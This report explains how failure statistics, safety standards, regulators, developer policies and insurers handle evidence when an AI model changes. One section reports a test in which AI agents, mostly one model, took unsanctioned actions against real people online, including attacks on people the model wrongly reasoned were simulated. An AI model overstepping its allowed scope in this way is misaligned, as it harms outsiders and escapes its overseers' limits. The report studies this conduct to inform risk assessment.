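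Adding a trend to the two-level statistical model is the natural repair. Let tⱼ be model j's generation, pⱼ its failure probability and xⱼ its number of failures in nⱼ demands:

log₁₀ pⱼ = α + β tⱼ + uⱼ
uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)
xⱼ | pⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

The slope β is the average change per generation, and uⱼ is how far model j lies from the trend. The analyst now has to judge only the departures from the trend exchangeable, not the models themselves. A forecast for the next model extends the line by one generation and adds a margin for τ. The forecast will fail if a new training method breaks the trend. Successive models from one developer may also depart from the trend in the same direction, and the analyst would then need a separate term for each developer.

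An example shows how much data the repair needs. Suppose testers have measured every model's failure rate precisely, so the only uncertainty comes from having few models. The rates centre on 1 in 1,000, and their base-10 logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical model's failure rate is about three times higher or lower than the centre. The table gives 95% ranges. The spread in the second column is this typical factor, and the trend column assumes the same scatter around the fitted line.

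| Models measured | Range for the true spread | Next model, no trend | Next model, trend fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 27 | Within a factor of 33 | Within a factor of 200 |
| 10 | 2.2 to 8.2 | Within a factor of 15 | Within a factor of 25 |
| 30 | 2.5 to 4.7 | Within a factor of 11 | Within a factor of 12 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | Within a factor of 9.5 | Within a factor of 9.5 |

With five models and no trend, the next model's failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 30. With a fitted trend, the range widens to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 5. Testing the same five models further would not narrow either range.

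Leaving out a real trend is no safer. If each generation halves the failure rate, the sixth model should fail about an eighth as often as the centre of the first five, so a forecast without the trend would be eight times too high. If the rate doubles with each generation, the forecast would be eight times too low. An analyst can narrow the ranges by assuming in advance how much models vary, as Jang did for Waymo's software releases, but the forecast then depends more on that assumption than on the models.

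### One model in seven

UK AISI, the government institute that later tested Astra, reported that AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. The institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the task. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its filters for hacking requests. According to Scientific American, the test covered seven models and both of Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

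Pooling the models gives a rate of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, which describes none of them well. If the institute had split the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have overstepped in about half of its runs, Sol in 6%, and the other five models in none. If the runs were also exchangeable, the chance that any one model would account for nine or more of the ten oversteps would be about one in eight million. Even if Mythos 5 had made half of all the runs, the chance that it would account for nine or more would be under 1%.

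Treating the five clean models as safe would also be a mistake, since 17 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 16%. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked people while reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they were part of the simulation. They found similar results in models from other providers, though the behaviour was most prominent in Mythos 5.

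A two-level analysis allows for both facts. Assuming an even split again, a beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 1.1 roughly fits the seven records. Under this distribution, an eighth model has a 72% chance of 17 clean runs and about a 6% chance of a true rate above one half. With a single shared rate of 8%, the chance of 17 clean runs would be only 23%, and a rate above one half would be impossible. The average rate is much the same in both analyses, but an assessor planning for the eighth model needs to prepare for a high rate. These figures rest on seven models and one challenge, so they are weak evidence about any other task.

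### First flights and first releases

Rocket engineers have long had to estimate the chance of failure for new designs that have no flight record. A rocket's operator needs this estimate to decide how large an area to clear beneath its path. U.S. launch-safety rules require the operator of a rocket with fewer than two flights to take account of earlier flights by vehicles that other operators developed and launched in similar circumstances.

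The estimate depends on what counts as similar. SpaceX's Falcon 1 (2006), Rocket Lab's Electron (2017), Virgin Orbit's LauncherOne (2020) and Firefly's Alpha (2021) were each their company's first orbital rocket, and none reached orbit on its first flight. Atlas V and Delta IV, from companies with decades of experience, both succeeded on their first flights in 2002. But Ariane 5 in 1996, Boeing's Delta III in 1998 and Japan's H3 in 2023 failed on their first flights despite their makers' experience. A few hand-picked examples can't give a failure rate, but these suggest that the maker's experience should be one of the labels.

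First flights make a usable reference class because most have the same goal, the result is public within minutes, and successes are recorded as reliably as failures. But the failure count depends on how failure is defined. On its first flight, Electron was flying normally when ground equipment lost contact and safety officers ended the flight. A customer with a satellite on board would count that as a failure, but it is poor evidence of a fault in the rocket.

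First releases of AI models lack most of these advantages. To build a comparable class, somebody would have to choose one outcome and one period in advance, such as a serious incident within 90 days of release, and record every release, including the uneventful ones. Each entry would need to include how much the model was used, because a widely used model has more chances to cause an incident. It would also need labels that analysts chose before they knew the outcome, such as the developer's experience, the model's capability and the tools it could control. The record should also include models that developers withheld after bad test results, because otherwise the class would cover only models that passed, like the 48 programs that survived screening.

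Many AI failures are never noticed, so a class of first releases would work best for results that every model produces under the same conditions. An independent tester could run the same tasks on every model just before release, including staged emergencies and tasks for groups of agents that can communicate. The tester would have to keep the tasks unchanged for years to measure a trend, and secret so that developers could not train on them.

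If 4 of 20 first releases had a serious incident, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from 6% to 44%, and sorting the releases by developer would leave even less evidence in each group. Such estimates would be far too imprecise to support a claim of one failure in a billion conversations, but they could still give a new model a defensible starting estimate for serious incidents. Analysts would then update that estimate with the model's own record, as they update the industry average for pump failures with a nuclear plant's own data.

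## How do standards, regulators and AI risk assessors treat a changed model?

A plant that replaces a worn pump with another of the same type keeps using the old failure record. When a company changes software or retrains an AI model, somebody has to decide whether the changed system still counts as the same type. Operators of industrial plants decide this themselves, under strict conditions. Makers of medical devices can agree on the answer with a regulator in advance. AI developers mostly decide on their own, though many have signed rules that apply to the decision in Europe.

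### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It prescribes methods for avoiding design faults. A plant can still keep a component that was developed without those methods but has worked for years, like the old sensors that Ladkin described, if the component is "proven in use". IEC 61511, the companion standard for process plants, has a similar route called "prior use". According to *Prior use*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, this route requires verifiable experience from "very similar applications" and exempts the plant from the standard's methods for avoiding systematic faults.

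The requirements for relying on an operating record are strict because the record takes the place of evidence about the design. According to the control-equipment maker Omron, if the new conditions of use "differ in any way" from the old ones, engineers must show by analysis and testing that undiscovered design faults are unlikely enough for the required level of safety. Omron also says that the claimed failure rate needs a sufficient statistical basis and that assessors must consider how complex and novel the component is.

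The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), from an industry group that promotes the standard, sets out the minimum a user needs to claim that a device is proven in use. This includes the hours in use, the device's firmware revisions, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, and a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. A safe failure shuts the plant down for no reason, while a dangerous one leaves it running when it should stop. An AI developer would likewise have to separate needless refusals from harmful answers.

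Such a developer could easily meet the statistical condition. For a system that rarely has to act, the standard's strictest level is less than one failure in 10,000 demands, and a popular model handles enough conversations in under half a minute to support that claim. Comparability is much harder to show, because retraining changes the device and users keep bringing new tasks to it. A revision log that listed only the weights would also have omitted Anthropic's 2025 server faults.

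Under both standards the end user makes the decision and keeps overall responsibility, even if a supplier does the assessment. This works when the end user is a plant owner who also keeps the pump records. But a company that builds a product on somebody else's AI model sees only its own conversations and may not learn when the developer changes how it serves the model, so the company would be responsible for a judgement that only the developer has the records to make.

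American nuclear regulators faced a claim of this kind between 2008 and 2010. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls that a company and its partner wanted to use existing software in new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. The regulator's team asked Loebl to search the literature for grounds to accept or reject the claim. By the rule of three, one installation that runs for 45 years without a failure supports an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 15 years, and a hundred such installations support one in 1,500 years. Both bounds describe the old plants, and the record may mislead, as Ariane 4's did, if a new reactor sends the software different signals. The "differ in any way" condition would have required Ariane 5's engineers to test the reused unit on the new trajectory.

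### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A medical AI program that its maker retrains every year could never become proven in use. Once the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a device, its maker must ordinarily make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress added an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can make the listed changes without a new submission.

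The FDA's guidance divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its maker might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, and to release the retrained version only if it finds at least 92% of the strokes in a test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The program has to keep its purpose, so the maker could not use the plan to turn it into a tumour detector.

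The regulator and the maker thus agree on what counts as the same device before either knows how the update will turn out. That stops the maker from picking a favourable test afterwards, but an inadequate update can still pass by chance. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the maker trains and tests ten of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A good protocol therefore has to limit the number of attempts or supply fresh test data.

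If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can lose ten points. The 2022 law guards against a similar buildup of losses from one product to the next. A maker can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally cleared, not an updated one.

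The method suits a device with one purpose and a measurable error. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models. Safety standards start from a product's intended use, but a frontier model has no short list of uses, and methods for anticipating its misuse are immature. A developer could still write a change plan for one behaviour, such as how often a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeds, and assess everything else from scratch.

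### The European Code and comparable models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories assess a model's risks in full before they release it, and again whenever something materially undermines their reasons for calling those risks acceptable. They need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

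Events that can force a new assessment include further training, access to new tools, more computing power during use, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident with this model or a similar one. When the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies itself, such as a certain amount of time or training compute. For its most capable models, it also sends the EU's AI Office an updated report every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

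Under the Code, one "model" can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. The developer assesses the risk from all the important versions together, including the most advanced version with few or no safeguards. When comparing two models, however, the developer uses one version of each.

Such comparisons matter because the Code lets a developer classify a new model as a "similarly safe or safer model" for a given kind of risk by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about and know of no difference between the two models that could be expected to raise the risk materially. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.

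*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has very little left to do for them. A model in this category needs no outside evaluators for the risk in question. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly reports are no longer required either. The developer decides whether a model qualifies, although the AI Office can examine that decision when checking compliance.

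A reference model must either have passed a full assessment whose report has reached the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. An older model can therefore qualify without any assessment under the Code, unless there is other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know the reference model in detail. For another company's model, this means having access to everything a full assessment would require, including the weights, so in practice developers will mostly compare a model with their own earlier ones.

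The Code could allow the drift that the FDA's rule prevents if each lightly assessed model became the reference for the next. It seems to rule this out by requiring that the reference model had a full assessment, which a model that skipped parts of the assessment did not have. But the Code doesn't say this explicitly, and a developer might argue that the reduced assessment was complete for that model.

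The benchmark condition assumes that a less capable model can do less harm. This is reasonable for knowledge of how to make a weapon, which a small model is unlikely to have if a larger model in the same family lacks it. The assumption is much weaker for behavioural faults. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, the models made more errors, which standard benchmarks missed. Only the condition about known differences could catch such a change, and only if the developer has looked for it.

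Benchmarks are also less precise than "no higher" suggests. If two models each answer a different set of 1,000 questions and get about half right, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is about 4.4 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 19,000 questions per model, or fewer if both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such uncertainty but doesn't specify how wide.

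A successor that scores clearly higher usually cannot use this route. The provision helps smaller models in the same family and minor updates more than it helps new flagship models, which need a full assessment even though they have the least operating experience of their own.

### When developers test again

Developers also publish their own rules for when a changed model needs new tests. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed. Anthropic defined this as at least four times the effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) or six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective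 compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered every frontier model the company planned to release. It also covered changes that made earlier reports inapplicable, such as publishing a model's weights, and smaller updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. It set no fixed multiple.

Claude Opus 4.1 shows how a developer can rely on an earlier model's results. Anthropic released it less than three months after Opus 4. In an addendum to Opus 4's system card, which describes that model's safety tests, the company reported that Opus 4.1 reached neither of the thresholds at which its policy requires a new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic ran some tests anyway.

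These triggers mostly track capability, but a model's behaviour can change while its capability stays the same. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with narrow retraining that used a tiny fraction of the computing in the original training run. A trigger based on months of progress would have come too late for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

| Rule | A changed system keeps its old evidence if | Who decides |
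|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, proven in use | The conditions of use are the same, or new analysis and tests cover the difference | The end user |
| FDA change plan | The change is on the authorised list and passes the agreed tests | The FDA beforehand, then the maker for each update |
| EU Code | The earlier assessment still fits, or the model is no riskier than an assessed reference | The developer, subject to checks by the AI Office |
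| Anthropic's policy in 2025 | The gain in effective compute and fine-tuning stays below a threshold | The developer |

### Risk estimates without failure records

Even if old evidence still applies, assessors have to turn it into an estimate of risk, and they have no population of past AI catastrophes to count. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the basic structure of the nuclear method but replaces the failure rates with bands. Unlike a reactor, a neural network has no obvious parts with their own failure rates, and further training can change how it makes decisions.

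The assessor works through a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and the tools it can use. For each aspect, the assessor traces how it could lead to harm in society, and also works backwards from possible harms to whatever could enable them. The assessor then places the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands, for instance one per order of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. The evidence can include tests of the model and earlier use of comparable systems. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

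Multiplying probabilities given as broad bands quickly widens the uncertainty. If a pathway has three steps and the assessor places the probability of each within a tenfold band, the lowest and highest possible products differ by a factor of 1,000. If the true values fall independently and evenly across the bands on a logarithmic scale, the central 90% of products still spans a factor of about 46. An assessor who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about the others, which pushes the product towards one end of the full range.

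For a changed model, the written assumptions may be more useful than the bands. An assessor can check which assumptions the update has undermined and revise only the pathways that rely on them. The bands are still judgements, and counting failures will not correct a bad one.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what the field still cannot do. It concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some cases in which people lose control of an AI system. In one of the approaches it compares, analysts divide an attack into stages and estimate how often attackers try, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Experts judge how far a model's benchmark results should raise these figures. The analysts then fit beta distributions to the experts' estimates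 and simulate the whole attack. These distributions summarise opinions, whereas the valve makers' distributions were based on counted failures.

Most such analyses assume that the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues doubt this, because a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from detection. If an attack has five steps and a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the attack is about 3% if the steps are independent, but 50% if the same underlying skill decides all five. Estimating the dependence directly requires considering each pair of parameters, and there are 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten.

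Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The workshop's substitutes test only part of an analysis. An analyst can vary the inputs to see which ones change the result, or check whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. These two checks measure only whether the analysis is consistent, so it could pass them and still be wrong about the world. Randomised trials can measure how much a model helps novice hackers with a task, and analysts can compare the results with the experts' assumptions.

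Jackson and colleagues also favour using several analyses, since agreement between them raises confidence and disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. They compare this with weather forecasting, where forecasters weight each method by its past success. Analysts of AI catastrophes have no track record on which to base the weights. The analyses may also share errors, particularly if they rely on the same experts. Some teams now use AI models in place of experts, which Jackson and colleagues warn is circular because the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

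Better incident records would help, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A report must identify the model, the chain of events and the root cause. The required contents don't include how much people used the model, so anyone trying to calculate a failure rate from the reports would have the same difficulty that Gentillon had with nuclear event reports. Signatories may also cover several similar incidents in one report, so even the number of failures could be unclear.

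The workshop did not agree on how often analysts should update their work. Participants generally thought that new evidence should trigger an update, such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption. Under a fixed calendar, analysts would fall behind in periods of rapid change and repeat work needlessly in quiet ones. The European Code uses both approaches. Certain events force a new assessment, and the most capable models also have a six-month limit. Participants also worried that the field has too few resources to keep up, a problem that frequent model releases would worsen because each one could invalidate assumptions across many analyses.

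### Insurers and losses that arrive together

Insurers have a financial reason to distinguish a population from a single design. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of making a claim for $1 million. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $130 million in fewer than one year in 200. If every claim instead comes from a single fault in a model that all the companies use, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Even if the shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each company's risk, a $10 billion year comes once in 1,000 years on average.

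Some insurers have responded by trying to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude liabilities linked to AI. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026.

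Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected at the outset. The insurer sets that expectation by examining one version of the tool. If the developer replaces that version during the policy year, the insurer is covering a system it hasn't examined.

An insurer could limit its losses by capping the total it will pay for claims traced to one model, or by spreading its business across customers of several developers. Spreading the business helps less than it appears to, because different models often make the same mistakes. It also requires the insurer to know which model each customer uses, including models inside software bought from somebody else.

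### The case for reusing evidence, and the case against

Assessing a changed model from scratch takes time and skilled people. The European Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for designing and running most model evaluations. Four weeks is between a quarter and a half of the time that each of Anthropic's first three Opus 4 models spent as the newest. Jackson and colleagues write that few experts understand both AI and the relevant danger, and that an expert who is repeating an old assessment cannot work on a new one.

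Requiring a full assessment after every change can also make systems less safe, because a developer may postpone a small repair and leave a known fault in service. Evidence from before an update is often still relevant, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged.

The strongest objection to reusing old evidence for a changed model is that the record covers only the faults somebody looked for. Reusing OpenAI's earlier tests would not have exposed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The developer also usually decides whether the old evidence applies, and it does so when competitors are releasing models and a delay would cost it money.

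Reuse can also make one mistaken assessment a common cause of error. If ten models qualify as safe by comparison with the same reference model, an error about that model affects all ten. The European Code addresses this by requiring a developer whose reference model loses its status to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment. But the developer has six months to do so, longer than any of those three Opus models remained the newest.

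Both sides have a stronger case for applying a predecessor's faults to a new model than for applying its clean record. Suppose that 10% of models have a certain fault, and that a model whose predecessor had it has a 50% chance of having it too. If the predecessor had the fault, the estimate for the new model rises from 10% to 50%. If thorough tests showed that the predecessor did not have it, the estimate falls only to about 5.6%. This supports the Code's rule that a serious incident with a similar model can force a new assessment. It also supports stricter conditions for letting a similar model's clean record replace an assessment.
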